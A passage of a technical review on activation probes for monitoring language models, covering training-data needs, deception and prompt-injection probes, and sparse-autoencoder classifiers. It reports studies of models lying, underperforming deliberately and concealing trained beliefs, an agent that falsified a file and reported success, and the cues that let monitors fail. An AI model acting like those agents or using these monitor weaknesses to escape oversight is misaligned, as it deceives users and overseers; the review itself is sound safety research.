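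Changing the prompt affected the level much more than adding data did, though not always for the better. A prompt with one sentence describing ToolACE and one for each label did 0.10 worse than the same generator's detailed prompt. Checkervarty also had Claude Opus 5 read samples from six of the test sets and write five prompts of about 500 words for each. For ToolACE, the resulting probes had fitted levels between 0.74 and 0.91, while going from 80 samples to 590 added only 0.02. On another test set, results from the five prompts differed by 0.23, but the half-gain size barely changed as long as a prompt stayed close to the kind of conversation being tested. These results are somewhat inflated because Claude had read evaluation samples. Even so, the best prompt for ToolACE did worse than real examples.

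Another approach used language models to find conversations that the probe got wrong, then added these to the training data and retrained the probe. Ten rounds of this, with the test conversations described to those models, raised the scores of instruction probes by 0.12, high-stakes probes by 0.05 and harmful probes by less than 0.01. No version beat the best ordinary prompt for its concept.

Deployed agents' conversations could well differ more from generated training data than ToolACE's do. ToolACE's conversations average about 800 tokens, compared with a median of 18,600 for the Beam probe's training data, and Checkervarty's probes read at most 1,024 tokens. A language model also wrote ToolACE, so "real" data here means data from the same source as the test set.

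### Breadth or depth

Much of the earlier advice was to collect more kinds of data instead of more samples of each kind. Kramár and colleagues called for diverse training data, and Checkervarty also points to a 2024 study of truthfulness probes by Junteng Liu and colleagues. Those probes did as well with 10 samples per dataset as with 800, but kept improving as the team added datasets. Checkervarty still recommends including every kind, but adds that the value of having many kinds depends on the concept. When the concept is high-stakes situations, one kind of data nearly covers the rest.

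The evidence for the amendment is limited. Checkervarty, the sole author, tested only three concepts, mostly with one probe design on one model. He also used spare real samples to decide when to stop training, which a team with no real data couldn't do. All the scores are AUROCs, which don't measure error rates at a fixed threshold.

The small half-gain sizes, in particular, may not carry over to harder data. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, built six datasets from minimal pairs, in which a positive and a negative example share all their text except the few words that decide the label. A request for a printer that can make passable "twenty pound notes", for instance, has a harmless twin about "stage money". They trained probes on up to a million labels for each of 20 models. Writing E for 1 − AUROC, N for the number of model parameters in billions and D for the number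 of labels, they found that

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N)

where E(N) is the lowest error the model allows and B is a constant fitted for each task and family of models. This is the same curve as Checkervarty's with k = 1, a starting AUROC of 0.5 and a half-gain size of B/√N. On true and false statements, a probe that reads every layer needed about 240 labels to make half its improvement on a model with 72 billion parameters, and 8,200 on one with half a billion.

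These numbers are far above 7 to 17. One reason may be that many other datasets are too easy. On some public safety datasets, Wu and Wei's probes were close to their best after only 32 labels, and word counts alone could often predict the label. Probe design also matters. A simpler probe that reads only the last token at one layer approached its best score with fewer labels. The statements also cover 37 types of fact, from birthplaces to political parties. If probes transfer poorly between these types, lack of coverage would explain some of the difference, but Wu and Wei didn't test this.

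The two studies also differ on how much the monitored model's size matters. Wu and Wei's formula predicts that the half-gain size falls about fivefold from a 1-billion-parameter model to a 27-billion-parameter model in the same family. Checkervarty tested four models spanning that range and found that the choice of model explained only 1% to 2% of the variation. But that analysis left out curves that never rose, and instruction probes on the 1-billion-parameter model learned almost nothing. Excluding the slowest-learning probes would make model size look less important than it is.

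Training probes on more varied data also has limits. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports results for Llama 3.1 8B probes trained on 28 datasets at a time and tested on a 29th. The best design averaged 0.918 on the unseen dataset, compared with 0.998 when training and test data came from the same sources.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tried to isolate the benefit of variety in the training data. They used guard models, which are language models fine-tuned as safety classifiers, and seven types of failure, including scheming, extreme flattery and lying about tool calls. For each type, they trained one guard model on the other six types. They compared it with six separate guard models, each trained on one of those six types, and counted a failure as caught if any of the six models flagged it.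 If variety helps beyond the chance that one of the six types resembles the seventh, the single model should catch more failures. It clearly did for some types, including scheming and hidden tool use, but for most types the two approaches caught similar shares. The comparison slightly favours the six models, because each had its own threshold with a false positive rate of 1%, so together they also raise more false alarms.

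Other evidence favours training sets that are both larger and more varied. *Activation Oracles* (2025) studies language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It reports that a more varied training set helped on most tests with the size held at 400,000 examples, and that increasing the varied set to a million helped further. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) reports that larger training sets narrowed the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar data for probes that detect prompt injection.

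A prompt injection is text planted in something an agent reads, such as an email, that tells the agent to do something its user didn't ask for. Work on detecting these attacks suggests that the choice of negative examples is also important, alongside the choice between breadth and depth. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found that the usual training data lets a probe succeed by tracking how far a conversation has gone, because the attacks appear at predictable moments. To fix this, they added hard negatives, some showing the same moment in the same task without the injection and others showing a harmless notice formatted like an attack.

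The classifier stayed the same and only the training data changed. In applications that the probe had seen in training, the false alarm rate fell from 59% to 17% on injection-free moments and from 95% to 11% on the harmless notices (medians over six models). In a related test, harmless examples from other moments in a conversation lowered the rate on injection-free moments only to 45%, while the matched moments alone lowered it to 22%.

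In applications the probe had never seen, the false alarm rate stayed low, but at the default threshold the probe flagged only 58% of attacks written as plain text, down from 89% with the original data. Training on three applications instead of two made little difference. Part of the loss came from the threshold, because the probe's scores were lower overall in new applications. Examples of ordinary traffic from the new application could help reset the threshold without any new examples of attacks.

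## Deception probes from simple lies to agent transcripts

Kale and Vishwanath traced their probes' false alarms to training data in which the attacks came at predictable moments. Deception probes have a similar weakness. The easiest way to collect lies from a model is to tell it to lie, so the lies in the training data usually come with that instruction, and a probe can succeed by detecting the instruction. Tests from 2026 suggest that several published probes rely on cues like this and work on only some unfamiliar kinds of lying.

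### True and false statements

Researchers trained early probes to detect false statements rather than deception. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt one such probe, a small neural network that reads activations from late layers of LLaMA 30B. They trained it on short true and false statements about subjects such as animals, cities and companies, and tested it on held-out statements about scientific facts. It labelled 81% to 83% of the held-out statements correctly, depending on the layer, but accuracy fell to between 37% and 41% on negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

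The probe did worse than guessing, which would have been right about 50% of the time, so its errors were systematic. It did better than a probe that ignored the word "not", which would give a negated statement the same label as the original and be right only about 18% of the time. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on negated facts only to between 53% and 60%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probe had probably learned a feature that accompanies truth in the training sentences but not in slightly different ones.

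Training on both affirmative and negated statements helps with this failure. *Truth is Universal* (2024) reports that such a probe reached 94% accuracy on simple statements and 95% on more complex lies. But sentences can differ in many ways besides negation. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a probe on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of factual questions. It was right 82.3% of the time on held-out questions from the same benchmark and 54.4% on eight other datasets. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 63.3% on those eight.

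When Liu and colleagues instead trained the probe on 41 datasets, none of which involved the same kinds of task as the eight test datasets, its accuracy on those eight rose to 69.2%. A probe also trained on examples from the eight reached 79.1%, so variety alone closed about 60% of the gap between the original probe and this one.

### From falsehood to deception

A truth probe is an imperfect deception detector even when it works. A model can say something false by mistake. It can also deceive with misleading statements, without saying anything false, and *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some models can do this reliably.

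In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to detect the intention to deceive. They told a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world. In both cases they inserted the same factual sentence as the model's reply, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal. They trained a logistic regression probe on all but the last five tokens of the reply, so that it couldn't rely on whether the finished sentence was true. The probe scores a new reply by averaging the scores of the reply's tokens.

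The team tried two other training sets. One contained short role-play scenarios in which a character had a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone. The other was a single question, "Are you being deceptive?", and the team computed the probe's direction by subtracting the activation for "No" from the activation for "Yes".

The test scenarios were much more realistic than the training data. In one, an agent trades shares on inside information and hides this from its manager. In another, a model deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, put the AUROCs on tests like these above 0.96, even though the probe was trained on one-sentence facts.

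The original study also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the released code for setting the threshold. After they corrected it, the share of deceptive replies caught fell to 73.2%. The correction does not change the AUROCs.

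### What a probe can learn from instruction pairs

Suppose we train a difference-of-means probe on these pairs. Let h(deceptive, x) be the activation for statement x after the deceptive instruction, and h(honest, x) the activation for the same statement after the honest one. The direction is

w = mean over x of [ h(deceptive, x) − h(honest, x) ]

Anything that depends only on the statement cancels, which removes the topic as a possible cue but leaves everything that the instruction changes. That could include an intention to deceive, the mention of deception in the prompt, or the act of playing a dishonest character. Logistic regression has no examples that would let it tell these apart, as with the invented formatting feature when it always matched the label.

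To measure how much the choice of instructions matters, Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair, the set of facts, the layer and the tokens used. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, and the set of facts explained only 2.5%. On Llama 3.3 70B the figures were 71.0% and 4.5%. They interpret this as evidence that the probes detect deceptive intent rather than content, but the same result would be expected if the probes detected the instruction. The comparison also depends on how widely each factor varied. Every fact set consisted of factual statements, so the result doesn't show that the rest of the training text is unimportant in general.

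von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested several possible cues separately. They had three models answer factual questions twice, once as an ordinary assistant and once as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In this first version, the system prompt alone reveals which answers are false. For a stricter test, they inserted both answers after the character's prompt, so a probe that only reads the prompt can't separate them.

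Three further tests set truth against another possible cue:

- *Likelihood.* Earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, which makes the false answer the more probable one.
- *Persona belief.* The prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but doesn't tell the model to say so.
- *Compliance.* The prompt asks for an answer in square brackets. For 7 + 6, the true answer appears as "(13)" and the false one as "[11]".

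The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. A score below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank false answers as more truthful than true ones.

| Training data | Persona, separate prompts | Persona, same prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction pairs (2025) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play (2025) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
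| Single question (2025) | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| True and false statements in chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Statements plus forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The probe trained on instruction pairs fell below chance when both answers followed the same prompt. The role-play probe's performance dropped less, and there was almost no drop for the probe trained on DolusChat, a dataset of about 130,000 replies that pairs truthful and dishonest replies to identical prompts. But DolusChat's truthful replies repeat what the system prompt says and its dishonest ones contradict it, which may be why that probe did so badly when the true answer broke an instruction.

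Every earlier probe except the single-question one scored below 0.5 on the compliance test. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest this happens because developers train models to be honest, so a dishonest reply normally breaks a rule, and a probe can detect the rule-breaking instead of the dishonesty.

To separate the two, they trained a new probe on true and false statements plus questions where the system prompt demands the wrong answer. In the added questions, the true answer is both disobedient and improbable. The perfect scores on likelihood and compliance are expected because the training data was built to remove those cues. The persona result is better evidence because the training data contained no personas, yet the score rose to 0.976, from 0.885 with a very similar training set that lacked the forced wrong answers.

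Other cues probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, an earlier probe passed all three extra tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 when both persona answers followed the same prompt. The labels are also debatable, since a model playing a flat-earther is arguably acting rather than lying. Von Klinski and colleagues count its false answers as lies because a user would see the same false content in both cases. A low score therefore shows that a probe doesn't track what the model would normally say is true, but doesn't necessarily show that it misses deliberate deception.

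### Different kinds of lying

The 2025 recipe also gave uneven results when Natarajan and colleagues tested it with Gemma 2 9B on ten datasets. They then wrote instruction pairs for 16 specific types of deception, such as concealment, bluffing and lying under pressure. The table shows results for five of the datasets and the average over all ten, including the score of whichever specific pair did best.

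| Test data | Original instruction pair | Best specific pair |
|---|---|---|
| Model explicitly told to lie in a persuasion game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Writing disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Repeating a lie when challenged | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Denying known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The original pair worked best when the model had been told to lie, as it had been in the probe training data. It scored close to chance on deliberate underperformance, although the 2025 study had reported success on that behaviour with a different model. The information was available in Gemma's activations, because probes trained on examples from the test datasets scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

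One example may explain why the original probe scored below chance on denying known facts. The prompt casts the model as a Boeing spokesperson who should protect the company's reputation, and a customer asks whether Boeing knew about software faults before two fatal crashes. The probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may score honest answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie, which fits the results on compliance. They also found that the probe flagged a lot of harmless fiction.

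The scores in the last column are higher than developers should expect in practice, because choosing the best pair required the test labels. A single pair, chosen on a small validation set, averaged only 0.721. Knowing the type of deception in advance helped on generated test sets, where the matching probe beat the original in 12 of 16 cases. But it ranked among the top three in only eight, so the types overlap. Natarajan and colleagues recommend that developers build a probe for each kind of deception that worries them most, instead of looking for one universal detector.

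Larger classifiers have the same difficulty. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to judge whether a reply was a lie, using lies that the models had produced under pressure in 12 different settings. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than prompting the model without fine-tuning. Transfer was better between types of lie that were similar on the surface. Training on false claims of being unable to make text pictures helped the models detect deliberately bad chess, which also involves pretended inability, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play.

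Combining datasets didn't improve transfer in Hopkins and colleagues' study, whereas Liu and colleagues found that it did for truthfulness. The difference may be due to scale, since Liu and colleagues had 41 datasets and Hopkins and colleagues trained on six of the 12 settings. The concept being probed may also matter, as it did in Checkervarty's experiments. If the model's representations of lying under social pressure and feigned inability have little in common, adding examples of one to the training data won't help a probe much in detecting the other.

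Some of the labels may also be wrong. When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 check theirs, about a quarter changed. They suggest that a model that gives in to a user's opinion may be responding automatically rather than planning to mislead, and that a model asked to play a role may temporarily hold different beliefs. A detector trained on such cases could learn to recognise agreement or a change of context instead of deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) had already argued in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

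### Lies that a model was trained to tell

A model with a hidden goal might lie even when its prompt doesn't tell it to. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that detectors often fail on new types of lie, particularly when the transcript alone doesn't reveal the lie. Cooney and colleagues tested this by training models to hide something. One set, for example, assumes that the user is female. These models use feminine forms when translating a sentence into French but deny knowing the user's gender when asked directly.

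To check that these models were lying, the team kept only replies where the model's written reasoning mentioned the hidden belief. They also tested whether the belief affected answers to new kinds of question. It did so 78% of the time in the better of the two gender models' base versions.

For comparison, the team built a set of about 5,000 answers to trivia questions, using 64 prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that encourage lying. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies left unflagged, so guessing scores 0.5. The instruction-pair probe had a median of 0.85 on prompted lies but scored 0.52 on the trained lies. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so it still ranked lies above honest replies to some extent, and part of the failure came from a threshold set on ordinary chat.

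Another probe generalized better from prompted lies to lies the model was trained to tell, though its balanced accuracy still fell from 0.81 to 0.65. After each reply, the team asked the model "did you lie?" and read the activation at its yes-or-no answer. They trained the probe on conversations that included this question, with some prompts telling the model to confess and others telling it to keep lying.

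The two probes seem to have failed for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues produced the gender behaviour with a prompt instead of fine-tuning, the follow-up probe scored 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning had made the lie harder to detect. The instruction-pair probe was near chance even with the prompt, when the model had not been fine-tuned, so its problem was evidently the unfamiliar kind of lie.

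More varied training data didn't solve this. With Natarajan and colleagues' training sets, the instruction-pair probe's median on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. A language model that read the written reasoning did best on trained lies, at 0.82, but the team had selected those examples because the reasoning revealed the lying model's belief.

### Lies told by agents

The insider-trading result is the clearest case of a deception probe trained on simple text and working in an agent scenario. But the agent there conceals the truth in a written message to a manager, so the text the probe scores is similar to a chat reply. In longer tasks, an agent's false claim may look ordinary until someone compares it with a tool's output from many steps earlier. High-stakes probes trained on generated conversations had already done worse on tool calls than on other text, and Natarajan and colleagues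 leave open whether their probes would work on agents.

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) collected false reports from agents doing everyday jobs with simulated email, shopping and music services. They added pressures such as corrupted files, usage limits and notices threatening the agent's future. In one task, the agent had to forward a return label whose attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user about the problem. Another, which scored higher for completing the task, wrote its own text file, gave it the original filename, and reported that it had sent the printable label.

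The transcripts averaged 16 turns. A language model compared each agent's claims with what the agent had seen and done, and classified between 0% and 25% of transcripts as deceptive, depending on the agent. Most of the deception was falsification (explicit false claims), with some concealment and very little evasive wording.

Zhang and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of these three behaviours, using real transcripts along with generated dialogues for the two rarer ones. On real transcripts from a Gemini agent, the falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979. The share of deceptive transcripts it caught depended heavily on the threshold:

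| False positive rate per neutral turn | Falsification probe | Three probes combined |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 17.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% | 35.9% |
| 5% | 100% | 74.4% |

The falsification column covers only 37 transcripts, so its percentages correspond to 7, 21 and 37 cases. The false positive rates are per turn, and each transcript has many turns, so the chance of at least one false alarm in a transcript is higher than those rates.

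The combined detector raises an alarm if any of the three probes does. At the 2% setting, it caught 14 deceptive transcripts while the falsification probe alone caught 21, even though the combined detector had two more to find. This is probably because the extra probes used up part of the permitted false alarms, which forced stricter thresholds. Adding a probe for every kind of deception, as Natarajan and colleagues suggest, can therefore make a monitor worse if some of the probes have little good training data.

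The probes were trained on agent transcripts, so these figures don't measure transfer from chat. Zhang and colleagues didn't run a chat-trained probe on the same transcripts, which would have shown how much the agent data helped. They also took the activations from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the finished transcripts. The probes can therefore detect a contradiction that GLM represents as it processes the text, but they have no access to whatever the original agent represented when it wrote the false report.

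## Dictionaries and linear probes compared on unfamiliar harmful prompts

Deception probes often fail on new kinds of lying because a linear probe can use any direction that separates its training examples, including one that represents obedience or role-playing. Since 2024, several teams have tested whether sparse dictionaries help. If each latent stands for one concept, a classifier limited to a few latents should be less likely to learn such coincidental differences, and a person could check what it had learned. On unfamiliar inputs, however, probes on raw activations have usually matched or beaten classifiers built on latents, with some exceptions.

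Three of the teams chose latents by comparing averages. They scored each latent i by how much its value zᵢ differs between the classes:

score = absolute value of [ mean zᵢ on harmful examples − mean zᵢ on harmless examples ]

They then fitted a logistic regression to the k highest-scoring latents, which is called a k-sparse SAE probe. The score has the same weakness as a difference-of-means probe. Suppose a latent for dangerous chemicals has the value 1 on 60% of harmful training prompts, a latent for question marks has the value 1 on 80% of harmless ones, and both are 0 on all other prompts. The scores are 0.6 and 0.8, so a probe with one latent would detect question marks. The other teams tested latents one at a time or gave the classifier all of them.

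### Google DeepMind's harmful-intent test

The best-known test appears in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, published in March 2025 by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They tried to recognise prompts in which a user asks for something harmful, whether or not the model would refuse. They used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

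To make the task harder, the researchers disguised some harmful prompts with jailbreaks, wordings meant to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. They also turned some harmful text into harmless prompts by giving the model a harmless task, such as counting the words in the text. The unfamiliar test set used different sources, different jailbreaks and different harmless tasks.

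| | Training and familiar test prompts | Unfamiliar test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful), Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful), an over-refusal benchmark, internal chat data |
| Jailbreaks | AIM, a role play, "cocky genius", an optimised suffix | "Evil confidant", "Pliny" |
| Harmless tasks | Count the words, ignore one instruction | Repeat in capitals, find synonyms |

The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the 4,046 training prompts and the 1,014 validation prompts, and 0.999 on the 3,850 unfamiliar prompts. No single SAE latent could separate even the training prompts well. SAE probes with more latents were nearly perfect on familiar prompts, though the number needed was about 20 according to the report's summary and 5 according to its detailed results. On unfamiliar prompts, they did clearly worse than the linear probe, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

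Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the dictionary's reconstructions instead of the real activations. With the original Gemma Scope dictionary, this lowered performance by 0.0018 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, about 27 times as much. A dictionary can therefore preserve almost all the information needed to classify familiar prompts and still lose information needed for unfamiliar ones.

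The team suspected that the original dictionary's fitting corpus, which contained no real conversations, was the cause. They trained new dictionaries on chat data alone and also fine-tuned the old ones on it. Both approaches helped by similar amounts, and fine-tuning closed about half the gap between SAE probes and the linear probe. Fine-tuning helped less with the reconstructions, where the loss on unfamiliar prompts fell by only about a fifth, from 0.048 to 0.039.

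Further changes to the fine-tuning made no clear difference. The team added the probe's own prompts to the data, sometimes repeating them many times, and tried resetting some latents at random so they could learn something new. If the only problem had been that harmful requests were too rare in the corpus, these changes should have helped. But fine-tuning was short and the results were noisy, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

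The comparison has two other limitations. The linear probe scored 0.999, so the dictionaries could hardly have done better. The dictionaries also helped the linear probe, because the team used their latents to find flaws in the training data. One of the best latents seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless prompts contained questions. The team removed such formatting differences before training either kind of probe. Otherwise, the linear probe might have learned them and generalised worse.

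The near-perfect score also may not be typical of linear probes. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests on four model families. On an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful, and a threshold chosen on one dataset didn't carry over to another.

### Sparse probing on 113 tasks

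Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, covered a much wider range of tasks, from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. They used Gemma 2 9B to test whether adding SAE probes to five standard methods would improve results. For each task, they selected the method with the best validation score, first from the five standard methods alone and then with SAE probes included, and compared the test scores of the two selections.

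With up to 1,024 training examples, this procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. SAE probes also didn't help on average when there were very few examples or the classes were unbalanced. When the researchers corrupted some labels, an SAE probe had no advantage over logistic regression.

Eight of the tasks had a shifted test set, in which the prompts were in another language, had altered names, or had cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Logistic regression on raw activations usually generalized better. On the task of detecting the phrase "living room" in a sentence, the most relevant latent had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 in French. Kantamneni and colleagues had the phrase translated into 15 languages and found that the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one.

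They also tried removing latents that looked irrelevant. For three tasks, a language model ranked the probe's eight latents by how well their descriptions fitted the task. On two of these tasks, keeping only the top-ranked latent raised AUROC on the shifted data, by 0.024 and 0.052. These gains were much smaller than the original losses, so irrelevant latents explained only part of those losses.

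### Answerable and unanswerable questions

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, studied the more abstract concept of whether a question can be answered from the information given. They used 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, to search a Gemma 2 dictionary of 131,000 latents for those that best separated answerable from unanswerable questions. The best latents correctly classified about 80% of held-out SQuAD questions, compared with about 90% for a linear probe.

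The study then tested the latents and the linear probe on four other datasets. A few latents matched the linear probe on a dataset with questions similar to SQuAD's. On questions about the ages of celebrities, some latents did well and the linear probe did badly. On yes-or-no questions, the latents did badly. Combining up to five latents improved accuracy on SQuAD but generally not on the other datasets. The linear probe's results on unfamiliar data also varied a lot between different samples of training questions, so the study doesn't clearly show which method is better.

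### Results that favour dictionaries

Anthropic had reported more encouraging results in October 2024, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers on synthetic prompts about biological weapons. They max-pooled the latents, keeping each one's highest value in the prompt. On synthetic test sets, the latents did about as well as raw activations or slightly better. The largest advantage was on prompts translated into other languages or encoded in formats such as base64, where the AUROC was 0.96 for latents and 0.90 for raw activations.

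The dictionary behind the 0.96 came from a training mixture with 90% biology text. Oversampling synthetic biology text improved the latent-based classifier on every test set except the one labelled "human", where raw activations also did better than latents. Since the training prompts were synthetic, the human set may be the best guide to real use. Consistent with the findings on chat templates, classifiers for a model trained with human and assistant markers worked better when the dictionary and the classifier had also been trained with those markers.

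Bricken and colleagues also found that instructions about academic formatting, such as word limits and italics, happened to correlate with harmless prompts in their data. A latent that responded to such instructions and counted towards "harmless" revealed this. When they added each of three such instructions to 300 harmful prompts, both classifiers rated almost all of the 900 resulting prompts as harmless. The classifier that used latents had still learned the coincidence, but the latents made it much easier to find. Phrases found by applying the same method to raw activations, such as thanking the model in advance, caused this error far less often.

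In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) ran a similar comparison on GPT-4o at OpenAI. They trained a dictionary of about 512,000 latents on 136 billion tokens of pretraining text, then on 7.7 billion tokens of conversation. The four tasks were detecting harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. On most tasks, max-pooled latents beat a probe on the last token's raw activation when there was enough labelled data.

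For harassment and violence, they also tested shifts from English to other languages and between single messages and longer conversations. In two of the four cases, latents generalised worse than raw activations with the same performance on familiar data, so a large, chat-trained dictionary was not enough to prevent the problem. Another method was to add a question after the text, such as whether it contained violence, and train a probe on the activation just before the model would answer. This probe matched or improved on the ordinary one in all four cases and needed less labelled data, but it requires running the model again.

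Dictionaries have their clearest advantage on a different kind of task, finding personal information in messages. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, a 2025 report from Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, describes probes that find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to a shopping company's AI agents. The team trained the probes on synthetic messages to protect privacy. On real messages in English and Japanese, SAE probes found more of the personal information than probes on raw activations, including several versions with attention pooling. A small language model fine-tuned for the task did as well or better, depending on the measure.

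### Why the findings differ

| Study | Task under shift | Text used to train the dictionary | Result on unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | Harmful intent | Pretraining text, then chat | Raw activations better |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Eight varied tasks | Pretraining text | Raw activations usually better |
| Heindrich and colleagues | Answerability | Pretraining text in chat format | Both vary widely |
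| Bricken and colleagues | Biological weapons | Text with extra synthetic biology | Latents better on translated and encoded prompts, worse on the human set |
| Tillman and Mossing | Harassment and violence | Pretraining text, then chat | Latents worse in two of four cases |
| Goodfire | Personal information | English and Japanese web text | Latents better |

Some of the apparent advantage of latents comes from pooling, because a max-pooled SAE probe uses the whole prompt while a last-token probe uses only one activation. Kantamneni and colleagues found that the SAE probe beat their baselines on 2.2% of tasks when both used only the last token. Max-pooling the latents raised this to 19.6%, but allowing the baseline to use attention pooling cut it to 8.7%. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels write that SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the researchers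 found a stronger baseline.

Tillman and Mossing didn't include an attention-pooled baseline, so pooling may explain part of their result on familiar data, but it can't explain everything. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that studies using pooling have reached opposite conclusions, and that isolating the effect of the baseline would require keeping the model, data and classifier the same. Goodfire's probes, which classify each token separately, also beat attention probes.

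The task probably matters too. A phone number is a concrete pattern that a few latents could plausibly capture, while harmful intent depends on what someone means to do with the answer. Goodfire suggests other reasons for its result, including a larger shift between training and test data, the use of Japanese, and a relatively small dictionary of 32,768 latents, which may split concepts less. In a follow-up test on synthetic messages, SAE probes beat probes on raw activations in Japanese and in mixed-language data but not in English alone, which fits the explanation about language. However, the Japanese test used a different version of the model and a wider dictionary, so language wasn't the only difference.

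Kantamneni and colleagues found no average benefit from SAEs with anywhere between 2 and 1,024 labelled examples. But an ordinary probe needs examples of both classes, so it can't be trained when there are no harmful ones. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) trains detectors on safe text alone and flags anything unusual. With one existing method, switching from raw activations to latents raised the average AUROC from 0.692 to 0.806 on models with at least 8 billion parameters. This gain is substantial, though the scores are modest compared with those of supervised probes on many datasets.

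### Three sources of failure

When an SAE probe fails on unfamiliar prompts, there are three possible reasons. The dictionary may be missing the concept, the concept may be spread over many latents, or the classifier may have chosen the wrong latents. Labelled examples of the unfamiliar prompts can help to distinguish them:

- If a linear probe trained on these examples works on raw activations but not on reconstructions, the dictionary has lost the concept.
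- If the probe works on reconstructions but no small set of latents does, the concept is spread out.
- If a small set works when chosen using the new examples, but the set chosen from the original training data doesn't, the problem is selection.

None of the studies in the table made all these comparisons on a single task. Google DeepMind's probes on reconstructions come closest to testing for a missing concept, but the team trained them only on familiar prompts, so some of the loss of 0.039 to 0.048 could come from a probe that learned the wrong direction. Bricken and colleagues trained a classifier on the part of the activation that the dictionary failed to reconstruct, and it did about as well as one trained on the latents. Their dictionary had evidently left out a lot of relevant information, although they suggest that the sparsity penalty may have caused this by making latents too weak,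 which would leave a trace of every concept in the reconstruction error.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, built artificial activations from known concepts, so they could check for missing concepts directly. They trained on some combinations of concepts and tested on others. They replaced the SAE's encoder, which computes latents in a single step, with a slower procedure that solves for the best sparse combination on each input. This barely helped as long as they kept the SAE's directions, many of which were wrong. With the true directions, the same procedure led to a classifier that was about 97% accurate on new combinations, even with 10,000 concepts.

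Better dictionaries might still beat linear probes. With up to 500 concepts, the slower procedure could learn good directions itself, and it reached 92% accuracy on new combinations, compared with 83% for a linear probe. In theory, if a model represents a million concepts with 100 active at once, recovering them requires about 920 dimensions with a nonlinear method and 20,000 with a linear one, ignoring constant factors. Typical activations have a few thousand dimensions. On eight text-classification tasks with Gemma 2 2B, the slower procedure averaged 95.8% accuracy, a linear probe 95.6% and an ordinary SAE 94.6%. Those tasks involved no distribution shift, so the advantage on new combinations remains untested on real language.

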